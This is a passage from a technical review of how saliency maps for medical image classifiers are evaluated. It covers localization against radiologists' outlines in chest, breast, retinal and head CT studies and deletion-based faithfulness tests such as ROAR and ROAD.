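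The score also depends on the area used for comparison. Suppose a breast fills half of a mammogram and a lesion covers 2% of the image. A map that is uniform over the breast and zero elsewhere gives the lesion 4% of its saliency. This map scores 1 bit when measured against the whole image, although it only separates the breast from the black background. Jaheen measures only within the breast, where the same map scores 0.

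Correcting for area is not enough when a finding usually occurs in the same place. The heart is in nearly the same position on every chest radiograph, so a map could mark it well without using the patient's image. Qiu tests for this by taking the box that a map produces and, without changing its size, shifting it, placing it at random or centring it on the image. The map must score higher than the best of these three controls. For an enlarged heart, a control box was correct every time, so a perfect score on that finding is no evidence that a map used the image to locate it. Excluding that finding lowered the average score of class activation maps from 0.49 to 0.42.

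Arun and colleagues used a different control. They averaged the radiologists' markings from their training and validation images into a single map and used it for every test patient. This fixed map reached an AUPRC of 0.142 for outlines of pneumothorax and 0.465 for boxes around pneumonia, and only one of eight saliency methods clearly beat it on both. A method with an AUPRC of 0.4 for pneumonia would therefore do worse than a map that ignores the patient's image, but its score would look reasonably good in a paper that left out this comparison.

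*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests models that answer questions about medical images. It compares how much a map overlaps the radiologist's box with how much it overlaps boxes that are shifted, far away or of random size. Such a control takes little extra work because it needs no new outlines or further training.

### Choices that change the score but not the map

Researchers must decide whether to count every finding that radiologists marked or only the true positives, which the classifier also flagged. Chapagai and colleagues report results for both options on radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Counting only true positives raised the hit rate of their DenseNet-121 from 0.54 to 0.69 but lowered that of their vision transformer from 0.37 to 0.15, which tripled the gap between the two models. In a mammography benchmark described by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable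 Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, three methods had hit rates between 0.30 and 0.41, and the same choice changed them by at most 0.01.

A score over all findings measures how often the map points to a patient's abnormality, whereas a score over true positives measures how well the map works when the classifier is correct. Neither includes false positives, because a healthy patient has no abnormality to outline. A doctor relying on the map as a warning needs to know what it looks like when the classifier wrongly flags a healthy patient, and a localization score doesn't measure that.

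Another choice is how close to the lesion a map's brightest point must be to count as a hit. Jaheen accepts points up to 5 mm outside the lesion, which is reasonable for a map that only has to direct attention. This tolerance makes the target area seven times as large for a round lesion 6 mm across, but only 36% larger for one 60 mm across. Jaheen raises the chance level to match the larger target. Comparing the hit rate with the chance level for the lesion alone would overstate the result, mostly for small lesions.

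A map's score also depends on whether the reference is a box or an outline. A round finding fills 79% of the smallest box around it, so a map that traced it perfectly would get an IoU of 0.79 against the box. Thin objects fill much less of their boxes. A chest drain 5 mm wide that runs diagonally across the film for 100 mm fills only 9%, so a perfect map of it would get an IoU of 0.09. But a map whose brightest point fell on healthy lung in the other 91% of the box would count as a hit.

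Outlines can also include normal tissue. In Jaheen's dataset, each outline surrounds a whole cluster of calcifications instead of a single speck. This raises the score expected by chance, and a map can score well by highlighting the normal tissue between the specks. On the slides of the womb lining, the experts' outlines were coarser than the maps, so the maps may have been right in some places where they were marked wrong. Pesapane and colleagues add that boxes may not capture signs without a clear edge, such as distorted breast tissue.

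Finally, a method's overall score depends on how the results for different findings are combined. The number of boxes per finding in ChestX-ray14 ranges from 79 for nodules to 180 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Suppose a method is correct for 60% of the atelectasis boxes and 10% of the nodule boxes. Pooling all the boxes gives 45%, while averaging the two percentages gives 35%. Both are legitimate, but both hide that the method is nearly useless for nodules. Reporting each finding separately avoids this, but the results are less certain. Qiu puts their standard deviation at 2 to 5 percentage points, so a small difference between two methods may be due to chance.

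### How often do researchers measure precision?

Most studies that display saliency maps don't compute any of these scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published from 2022 to 2026. Only six (9.8%) formally compared the explanation with a marked region. In 56 of the studies, researchers checked in some way that the explanation fell on plausible anatomy, but mostly by eye, and no study tested faithfulness.

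The 9.8% figure is a little unfair, because some of the studies had no abnormality to outline. Fifteen were about forensic dentistry, which includes tasks such as estimating a person's age from their teeth. Without them, the share is six of 46, or 13%. Even among the 13 studies of tooth decay, where a dentist could mark the decayed area, only three measured localization.

Pesapane and colleagues found somewhat better practice in mammography, though in only 14 studies. Five judged their explanations by appearance alone, seven measured them on the data used to develop the model, and two also tested them on data from elsewhere. Not all nine studies that took measurements compared a map with a lesion. One measured whether a model that predicts future cancer relied more on one breast than the other. Agreement with a lesion may be the wrong test for such a model, since a woman who develops cancer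 in five years may have no lesion to outline today. The review also excluded preprints and conference papers, where engineers publish much of their work on testing maps, so it may understate how often they test them.

Even the studies that measure localization are hard to compare. One mammography study in the review reports hit rates of 0.56 and 0.64, above the benchmark's 0.30 to 0.41, while another reports that the map overlapped with 60% to 64% of the lesion area. Pesapane and colleagues warn against pooling these results. The studies used different images and methods, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from better maps and how much from larger lesions without a chance level for each study.

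## Do current maps find abnormalities as well as radiologists do?

A map's score is easier to interpret if radiologists are scored on the same images against the same outlines. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest radiographs in 2022, in a benchmark called CheXlocalize. Its classifiers are old, but researchers still use its outlines, and Qiu knows of no other collection of chest radiographs that allows the same comparison.

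### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Saporta and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 and two other convolutional networks on image-level labels from Stanford Hospital. They tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on 668 radiographs from 500 patients. The ten findings included an enlarged heart, lung lesions (nodules and masses) and one non-disease category, support devices (pacemakers, tubes and lines).

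Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, providing a human benchmark for the saliency maps. Their average IoU was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72 out of a possible 1.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did better than the other combinations, but on average its IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. These differences are relative, so if radiologists hit 90 findings out of 100, a hit rate 29.4% lower would mean about 64. Grad-CAM was significantly worse on IoU for five of the ten findings and on hit rate for seven.

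The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap. Saporta and colleagues used Otsu's method, which can more than halve the IoU of a good map. But when they tried cut-offs tuned on other radiographs, they found no significant difference in how the maps compared with the radiologists.

The comparison was not quite even. The radiologists knew which findings each patient had, whereas the classifier had to detect them. But Saporta and colleagues scored the maps only for findings that the classifier had correctly flagged. They also averaged the maps from many trained copies of a network. A single copy had a lower IoU for all ten findings, so a hospital that runs one network would probably get worse maps.

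The largest gap was for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Few patients in the collection had such a lesion, and Chapagai and colleagues count only 10 among the 720 radiographs they took from it. The 95% confidence interval for the IoU deficit is therefore wide, from 59% to 88%, but even 59% is a large deficit.

The result for support devices is the most worrying for anyone who audits classifiers. The classifier detected devices almost perfectly (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. An auditor who sees no highlight on a chest drain therefore can't conclude that the classifier ignores it.

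### Small and thin findings

Saporta and colleagues measured how localization depends on the size and shape of a finding. They rescaled each property to run from 0 to 1 within each type of finding and fitted a straight line relating it to IoU. IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest example to the largest and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most elongated. It also fell by 0.26 as outlines filled less of the tightest rectangle around them. These effects overlap because each line used only one property, and some findings, such as tubes, are both small and elongated.

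Size affects IoU partly because an error of a few millimetres lowers it much more for a small region than for a large one. But this applies to radiologists too, and Grad-CAM fell further behind them when the finding was small or had a complicated shape.

Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is responsible, and a rough calculation for tubes supports them. On the 10 by 10 grid described earlier, a cell is 35 mm wide, so a tube 5 mm wide running straight down the film fills about 14% of each cell it crosses. If Grad-CAM marked exactly those cells, its IoU would be 0.14. The measured IoU for support devices was 0.163. The coarse grid also lowers the hit rate, because the brightest point lies at the centre of a cell and a thin tube usually passes to one side of it.

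### Why did Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings?

Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (fluid or other material replacing the air in part of the lung). For consolidation, its IoU was 128.1% higher. However, its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

Qiu later measured the two sets of outlines and found a likely reason. The second group of radiologists drew smaller outlines than the first, although both had the same instructions. The second group's outline was larger than the reference outline in only 15% of cases and typically had 68% of its area, which limits the IoU to 0.68.

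Suppose the reference outline of a consolidation covers 20% of the film, and a second radiologist marks only the densest part, which covers 6%. The radiologist's IoU is 0.30. A Grad-CAM patch that covers 18% of the film inside the reference outline and 7% outside it has an IoU of 0.67, more than twice the radiologist's, even though it includes normal lung and the radiologist's outline does not.

Consolidation and atelectasis often have vague edges, so radiologists can outline larger or smaller areas. Grad-CAM's advantage on these findings therefore probably reflects how much tissue each group of radiologists chose to include, not that Grad-CAM located the disease more accurately. Qiu's measurements combine all the findings, so they do not prove this for consolidation and atelectasis.

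### Is the classifier or the map at fault?

A poor score in CheXlocalize has three possible explanations: the classifier used the wrong part of the image and the map showed this correctly, the classifier used the right part but the map showed it incorrectly, or both were wrong. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which applied. They were most worried about a good classifier with a bad map, because a hospital might reject the classifier on the basis of the map.

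Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's IoU tended to be higher when the classifier was more confident, with a correlation of 0.285 across all findings. This is limited evidence that doctors can trust the map when confidence is high, because the correlation comes partly from how they handled low-confidence maps. For this analysis, they blanked the map whenever confidence was below a threshold, and a blank map has an IoU of zero. Among correctly flagged cases, confidence was related to the hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

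### Later tests on chest radiographs

Saliency maps still locate abnormalities less reliably than radiologists do. In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported Grad-CAM hit rates of at most 0.575 on a set of Stanford findings for which radiologists reached 0.888.

Qiu gave the maps a harder test, using the control described earlier, in which a map's own box must score higher than copies of itself in other positions. On the CheXlocalize radiographs, class activation maps and Grad-CAM each beat the copies reliably on only two or three findings out of eight to ten. By one measure of overlap, Grad-CAM's average accuracy was 0.598 and the copies' was 0.606, so the position of its boxes added nothing overall. On ChestX-ray14, the two methods beat the copies reliably on two to four findings out of seven.

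Qiu also applied the test to radiologists, because these counts would mean little if nobody could pass it. The radiologists' boxes beat the moved copies on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group's outlines served as the reference. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because it includes only findings that both groups had marked. The study is also a single-author preprint. Its statistical test is strict, so the true counts for the maps may be higher than reported.

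A map can contain real information and still be of little use, as the results for nodules show. On ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM's box passed a lenient overlap rule for only 13% of nodules. Moved copies of the box passed even less often. In each of three training runs, only one of the two boxes passed for seven to ten nodules, and it was always Grad-CAM's.

### Mammograms

Grad-CAM's cells are finer on mammograms, so the grid should be less of an obstacle there. The benchmark from the previous section, with hit rates between 0.30 and 0.41, is a fairly large test of this. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, collected mammograms from 2,992 women at three hospitals, half of whom had cancer confirmed by pathology. Three breast radiologists used the pathology reports to agree on a box around each cancer.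 The researchers set aside the mammograms of a quarter of the women for testing.

The classifier was correct for 80% of the test cases. Grad-CAM had the highest hit rate, 41% of the cancers, although the differences between the three methods were not significant. The scoring was generous, because it counted a hit if the map's brightest point was within 15 pixels of the box. The software had shrunk each image to 512 by 512 pixels, so this tolerance was about 6 mm if a breast was 200 mm high.

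Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, tested four published classifiers on mammograms from a hospital that had not supplied their training images. The mammograms came from 191 Finnish women with cancers found at screening and 191 healthy women of the same age. Two radiologists outlined the cancers, and the researchers compared the outlines with Grad-CAM maps. For each mammogram, they chose the cut-off that gave the best overlap with the outline. Doing this requires knowing where the cancer is, which is impossible in practice, so the results are close to the best these maps could achieve.

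The median Dice scores still ranged only from 0.04 to 0.38, which correspond to IoUs of 0.02 and 0.23. Results varied greatly from image to image. The system with the median of 0.38 must have scored above 0.61 on at least a quarter of the mammograms, so some of its maps matched the cancer fairly well.

The system with the best AUROC had the lowest overlap. Pertuz and colleagues infer that successful systems use information from large parts of the breast rather than relying mainly on lesions. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because four systems are too few to establish a pattern, and the best of them reached an AUROC of only about 0.69, although its developers had reported 0.95 on their own test images. As in CheXlocalize, the map may also have been an inaccurate picture of what the classifier used.

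### Dense breasts

Average scores can hide the fact that maps are worse for some groups of patients. Dense breasts contain a large share of glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. This makes cancers in dense breasts harder for radiologists to see, so a reliable map would be especially useful. Jaheen examined whether maps are as good for these patients, using 632 mammogram views of dense breasts and 713 of less dense ones. Every view had a malignant lesion, and the views came from 751 patients in total.

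Jaheen made Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps for three networks, testing each view with a classifier trained without that patient's images. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was on or within 5 mm of the lesion for 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense breasts.

Both figures are far above chance. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. In a breast of 180 square centimetres, a round lesion of that size would be about 17 mm across. With the 5 mm margin, the target would cover about 3% of the breast, so a random point would hit it about 3% of the time. Chance does not explain the difference between the two groups, since a random point would succeed slightly more often in dense breasts.

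#### The effect of calcifications

Calcifications made up 58.7% of lesions in dense breasts but only 31.8% in the others, and maps locate them poorly. Relative to the rest of the breast, a mass was on average about 3.5 times as bright on the map as a calcification cluster. This difference in lesion types can lower the hit rate in dense breasts even if density itself has no effect. For example, a method that hits 70% of masses and 40% of calcifications regardless of density would hit about 52% of lesions in dense breasts and 60% in the others.

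Jaheen therefore used a regression to compare similar lesions, adjusting for lesion type and size, breast size, view angle, whether there were several lesions or unclear edges, and a proxy for the scanner or hospital that produced the image. The table shows the gaps before and after adjustment. The last two columns compare how bright the lesion was on the map relative to the rest of the breast.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers in dense breasts, compared with others | The same, adjusted | Relative brightness of the lesion in dense breasts | The same, adjusted |
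|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.1 fewer | 7.6 fewer | 45% lower | 10% lower |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.4 fewer | 3.7 fewer | 35% lower | 7% higher |
| Occlusion | 12.7 fewer | 6.8 fewer | 59% lower | 32% lower |

Only occlusion's gap in brightness remained significant after adjustment and correction for multiple tests. This gap came mostly from one of the three networks, and it was no longer significant when Jaheen let the effect of each factor differ between methods. The remaining gaps in hit rate were not significant after correction, but they are large enough to matter if they are real. They were concentrated in masses, and Grad-CAM missed 12 more of every 100 masses in dense breasts.

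Whether the adjusted figures are the right ones is debatable. Dense tissue hides masses more easily than it hides bright specks of calcium, so density may be one reason the cancers found in dense breasts are so often calcifications. If so, adjusting for lesion type removes part of the effect of density. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that precede the choice of lesion, such as breast size and scanner, Grad-CAM's relative brightness was 30% lower in dense breasts. The unadjusted figures describe what happens to patients. Whatever the cause, a woman with dense breasts is more likely to get a map that points to the wrong place.

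#### What caused the rest?

Jaheen tried to separate the effects of the image, the classifier and the map, which Saporta and colleagues could not do. A simple filter that marks spots brighter than their surroundings, without using a classifier, also did worse in dense breasts. Lesions stand out less there, which explains part of the problem. Performance dropped more for all three saliency methods than for the filter, but only occlusion's drop was clearly larger after correction.

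The classifiers also contributed, with an average AUROC of 0.755 in dense breasts and 0.820 in the others. When Jaheen replaced the lesion with tissue like that around it, the malignancy score fell less in dense breasts, which suggests that the classifiers relied less on the lesion there. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have accurately shown that the classifier was using something else.

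The audit, a preprint by a single author, used one collection of digitized films, and digital mammograms may give different results. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the classifiers had to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, not find cancer among normal mammograms. The data included no cancers that were completely hidden by dense tissue. The audit can't show how the maps compare with radiologists, because radiologists found every lesion and drew every outline.

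### Retinal photographs

Saliency maps of retinal photographs do not seem to be much better, even though these photographs show disease directly on a visible surface, without ribs or other tissue in front. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for signs of it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, particularly an enlarged cup, the hollow at the disc's center. The researchers trained 20 networks on photographs of this area and applied nine saliency methods.

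Sigut and colleagues calculated which parts of the picture tended to matter most across many patients, rather than scoring each map against an outline. The results generally did not match medical criteria. The two sides of the disc and the background were especially influential, and different methods often gave different results. The networks classified most of the test collections reasonably well, so they may have used signs that doctors do not. Whether or not they did, the maps would be little help to a doctor who wanted to check a diagnosis against the usual signs.

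Diabetic eye disease has small, distinct lesions, which are better suited to comparison with outlines. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tested ten methods and found large differences between the highlighted areas and experts' markings, according to a summary by Sigut and colleagues. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* points out that researchers in this field typically show maps for a few selected images and take them as evidence that the classifier is trustworthy.

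The doctors' outlines of such small lesions are also a problem. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, are among the earliest signs of the disease. *Look at What Matters* (2026) finds that the median marked area for a microaneurysm is 12 pixels in one public collection, 21 in another and 78 in a third. In the collection with the largest markings, the paper's own method scored substantially higher when responses close to a lesion no longer counted as errors. A low score for microaneurysms may therefore be due as much to the doctors' markings as to the map.

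### Bleeding on head CT

Some of the most favourable results come from CT scans of the head. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, describes a classifier for bleeding inside the skull. Neuroradiologists marked the centre of each bleed with a point, and 78% of these points lay inside the area Grad-CAM highlighted.

The radiologist marked the point and the map supplied the area, so a larger highlight always captures at least as many points, and a map that coloured the whole brain would score 100%. The 78% is therefore not the same as a hit rate. It would be excellent if the highlights covered 5% of the brain but unimpressive if they covered 60%, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how much they covered.

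Doctors who examined maps for another system were less satisfied. According to *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*, even maps that the doctors judged correct did not line up perfectly with the bleed. In slices with bleeding into the space around the brain, the system often seemed to focus on the eye sockets, sinuses or nasal cavities.

The worst maps were for the general label "any bleeding". A system can assign this label correctly after detecting a single bleed, so training does not reward it for finding the others, but the doctors expected the map to show them all. The same problem can arise wherever one label covers several lesions. For example, a lung nodule classifier may give a high score because of one nodule and leave a second unmarked on the map.

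Map quality also depends on the method. In *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, two observers rated maps of bleeding on a four-point scale. Both scored NormGrad, which produces finer maps, higher than Grad-CAM, with averages of 3.3 and 3.1 compared with 2.1 and 1.8. They rated quality by eye, so the scores don't measure how many millimetres either method was off.

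For aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), *Cerebrovascular diagnosis using CTA-based intracranial aneurysm classification via transfer learning* reports "good alignment" between Grad-CAM and experts' outlines. The maps were more sharply focused when the network had first been trained on other images. The article describes its networks as both classifying and outlining aneurysms. If the researchers used outlines in training, the good alignment would be little evidence that Grad-CAM works as well on an ordinary classifier trained only on image-level labels.

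### Which findings do maps locate well?

The results differ more between findings than between most methods. In the table, "moved boxes" refers to Qiu's control.

| Finding | Result | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Hit rate up to 0.964 (Chapagai and colleagues) | A box in a fixed position does as well |
| Fluid around the lung | Accounts for a third of Grad-CAM's total advantage over moved boxes on ChestX-ray14 (Qiu) | The map uses the patient's image to find it |
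| Consolidation | IoU more than twice the radiologists' (CheXlocalize) | Probably due to generous reference outlines |
| Lung nodule or mass | IoU 76.2% below the radiologists' (CheXlocalize) | Few cases, but a very large gap |
| Tubes, lines and pacemakers | Hit rate 0.355 (CheXlocalize) | Too thin for the grid |
| Thickened lining of the lung | Hit rate as low as 0.053 (Chapagai and colleagues) | Thin, and at the edge of the lung |
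| Breast calcifications | About 3.5 times less bright than masses, relative to the rest of the breast (Jaheen) | Each outline surrounds a whole cluster |

Maps do best on large findings with a predictable position, such as an enlarged heart. Doctors need the least help with these because they are hard to overlook. A map that reliably found nodules would be valuable because doctors can easily miss them. Small findings also require more precision.

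The maps tested in these studies are not precise enough for the more demanding tasks. Even checking a single output often requires an error of no more than about 5 mm, and in Jaheen's data, Grad-CAM's brightest point was more than 5 mm outside the cancer in about half of all views. Even a point close enough to count as a hit would not be precise enough to aim a biopsy, because it can lie 5 mm outside the lesion.

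These results are less informative about whether a map can direct a doctor's attention on a chest radiograph, where an error of about 30 mm may be acceptable if the doctor searches around the point. A hit rate counts a brightest point 10 mm from a nodule as a miss, just like one in the opposite lung. Under Qiu's overlap rule, a roughly correct map can also fail because its box is too large. To settle the question, researchers would have to report the distance in millimetres from the brightest point to the finding, and the share of patients for whom it is under 30 mm.

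## Does the map mark the pixels the model used?

When a saliency map misses a cancer, either the map is wrong or the classifier relied on something else, and a radiologist's outline can't show which. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed removing the pixels the map ranks highest and measuring how the classifier's score changes, which requires no human outline.

### Testing a map by removal

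The software ranks the pixels from most to least salient, removes them a few at a time, and runs the classifier again after each step. If *f*(*k*) is the classifier's score after *k* of *K* equal steps, the deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

*D* = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*f*(*k* − 1) + *f*(*k*)] / 2, for *k* = 1 to *K*

A faithful map makes the score fall early, so a small area is good.

Suppose a classifier gives a radiograph a nodule score of 0.9, and the software removes a tenth of the image at each step. If it removes the most salient pixels first, the score falls to 0.3, then to 0.1, and stays there. The area under the curve of score against fraction removed is 0.16. If it removes the least salient pixels first, the score stays at 0.9 until only a fifth of the image is left, then falls to 0.7 and finally 0.1, for an area of 0.84. The large difference suggests that the map ranked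 the pixels well. An uninformative map would give about the same area in both directions, for instance 0.5 if the score fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1.

The insertion score reverses the procedure by starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the most salient pixels first. A faithful map makes the classifier's confidence rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. Researchers need to compare either score with the result for a random pixel order, because the area also depends on how confident the classifier was on the original image and how sensitive it is to any damage to the image.

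### Why the fill matters

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because an oval piece of the photograph on a plain background could look like a balloon, and the score would then reflect the piece's shape instead of its content.

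In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how serious this problem is. When they blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, changed its answer to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". It was wrong whether they covered the most salient patches, the least salient or a random selection. Once they had covered a quarter of an image, the network's answers were mostly unrelated to what was still visible.

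A deletion test on such a network measures how it reacts to black squares. Jain and colleagues compared LIME maps made for the ResNet-50 with maps made for other networks and with random maps. Covering the patches a map ranked highest changed the ResNet-50's answer about equally often whichever map was used, so the test couldn't tell a real explanation from a random one.

One remedy is to retrain the network on images with deleted pixels, so that the test images resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), and reports that accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it. Much of the accuracy drop in an ordinary deletion test can therefore come from the values that replace the deleted pixels.

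But the retrained classifier is a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a nodule and a lead marker both predict the label, and the original classifier used only the marker. A faithful map highlights the marker, the software removes it from every image, and the retrained classifier learns to use the nodule instead. Accuracy stays high, so the map scores poorly even though it correctly marked the pixels the original classifier used.

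In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified a second problem with retraining. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a good map leads the software to blank out the object, and the retrained network can tell the answer from the position of the hole. They trained a network only on the locations of the blanked-out pixels. For one saliency method, it correctly classified almost 80% of a set of small everyday pictures, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

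### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues therefore designed a fill that is hard to recognize. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

*x* = (1/6) × (sum of the four pixels beside, above and below) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal pixels)

If the four direct neighbours have a brightness of 60 and the four diagonal ones 90, the direct neighbours contribute 40 and the diagonal ones 30, so the new value is 70. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

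Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most salient pixels first, and again by removing the least salient first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant value, the two rankings were unrelated. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. ROAD's fill raised it to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Since retraining now made little difference, they dropped it, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

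ROAD was tested on everyday photographs, so its success on radiographs is less certain. It should work well for a 6 mm nodule surrounded by clear lung, because the surrounding pixels would fill the gap with something like lung. But if the software removed only the middle of the nodule, the fill would come from the nodule's own rim and largely restore it. A fluid collection covering a third of the lung would be replaced by a smooth gradient without ribs or vessels, unlike any real radiograph.

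ROAD also seems to favour coarse maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before testing them. Blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons and the ROAR result in 76 of 81, although some differences were small. Blurring uses no information about the classifier, so it can't make a map more informative about what the classifier used.

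The likely reason is that a blurred map causes pixels to be removed in solid blocks. In a test on photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the classifier. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from the remaining ones, particularly with ROAD's method of filling gaps, while a block can hide the whole bird. A developer who used ROAD to choose between Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method might therefore choose Grad-CAM because its maps are coarse.

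Other versions of the test have different biases. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on ordinary deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. So if two maps rank the important regions equally well, the sharper one can get a higher or lower faithfulness score, depending on the test.

### Removing patches from a transformer

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because they process an image as a set of separate tokens. The software can drop the tokens for the unwanted patches, or use attention masking to stop the network from using them, so the missing pixels don't have to be replaced with anything.

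Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its original answer even when they dropped large parts of the image. When they dropped the patches that LIME ranked as most important to the transformer, its answer changed much sooner than when they dropped random patches. The removal test could therefore distinguish a real explanation from a random one without retraining the model.

Attention masking can't remove anything smaller than one patch. In the chest radiograph transformer described earlier, a patch measures 17.5 by 21.5 mm. If a nodule and a rib lie in the same patch, the test removes both, so it can't show which one the classifier used.

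### A case study on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the choice of faithfulness test affects the result for medical images. They trained a transformer on 792 3D MRI scans of single breasts to classify each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, though it separated malignant scans from the others fairly well (AUROC 0.81).

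They compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout give one map for all classes. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give a separate map for each class, as do Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout, which combine attention weights with gradients. They removed patches 5% at a time in four ways: replacing them with a black value far below anything in the scans, replacing them with a white value far above, replacing them with the darkest value in the same scan, or using attention masking.

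The table shows the deletion scores of four class-specific methods and of a random order. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
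| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With three classes, a classifier that ignored the scan would average 0.333. All the scores in the black column are close to that, so a few black patches probably stopped the classifier from using the rest of the scan. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176.

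Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled way to remove a patch. For networks that don't allow it, filling patches with the darkest value in the scan seems a reasonable alternative. In their results, this separated Grad-CAM from the random order by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking did.

Gradient attention rollout ranked first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this change in ranking could be due to chance. With attention masking, the two methods tied on deletion. Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion, and gradient attention rollout was ahead when only the first 30% of the steps counted. GMAR's result is unclear because the paper gives two deletion scores for it with attention masking, about 0.41 in one table and 0.45 in another.

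Whether the maps were specific to a class made a much larger difference. Attention rollout's maps are not, which puts it at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the score for one class. To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout's 0.413. They recommend evaluating the two kinds of map separately. The class-specific result is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know why the software reported cancer.

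The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In the malignant scan shown in the paper, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, but Grad-CAM had one of the two best deletion scores overall. A doctor choosing by eye would probably have preferred a sharper map that was less faithful by this test. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that developers should measure faithfulness before anyone interprets a map clinically.

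The ranking of methods may not hold for other classifiers. In earlier tests on blood cells and breast ultrasound, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than gradient attention rollout for two of the four transformers and worse scores for the other two, on both sets of images. These scores don't support the conclusion Barekatain and Glocker (2025) drew from the tests in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, that Grad-CAM was consistently better. Outside medicine, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that Grad-CAM on a small transformer did no better than a random order (0.492 against 0.480), while attention rollout scored 0.221. A developer therefore has to test the method on the classifier the hospital will use.

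### Does better localization make a map more faithful?

Developers can train a classifier to produce maps that look better. Akter and colleagues tested one such technique, contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, on the 3,064 brain tumour slices described earlier. It trains the classifier so that its map moves with the image. For example, the Grad-CAM map of a slice flipped from left to right should match the flipped map of the original slice and differ from the maps of other slices.

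For slice *i* in a batch, the technique adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

*L*ᵢ = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) ]

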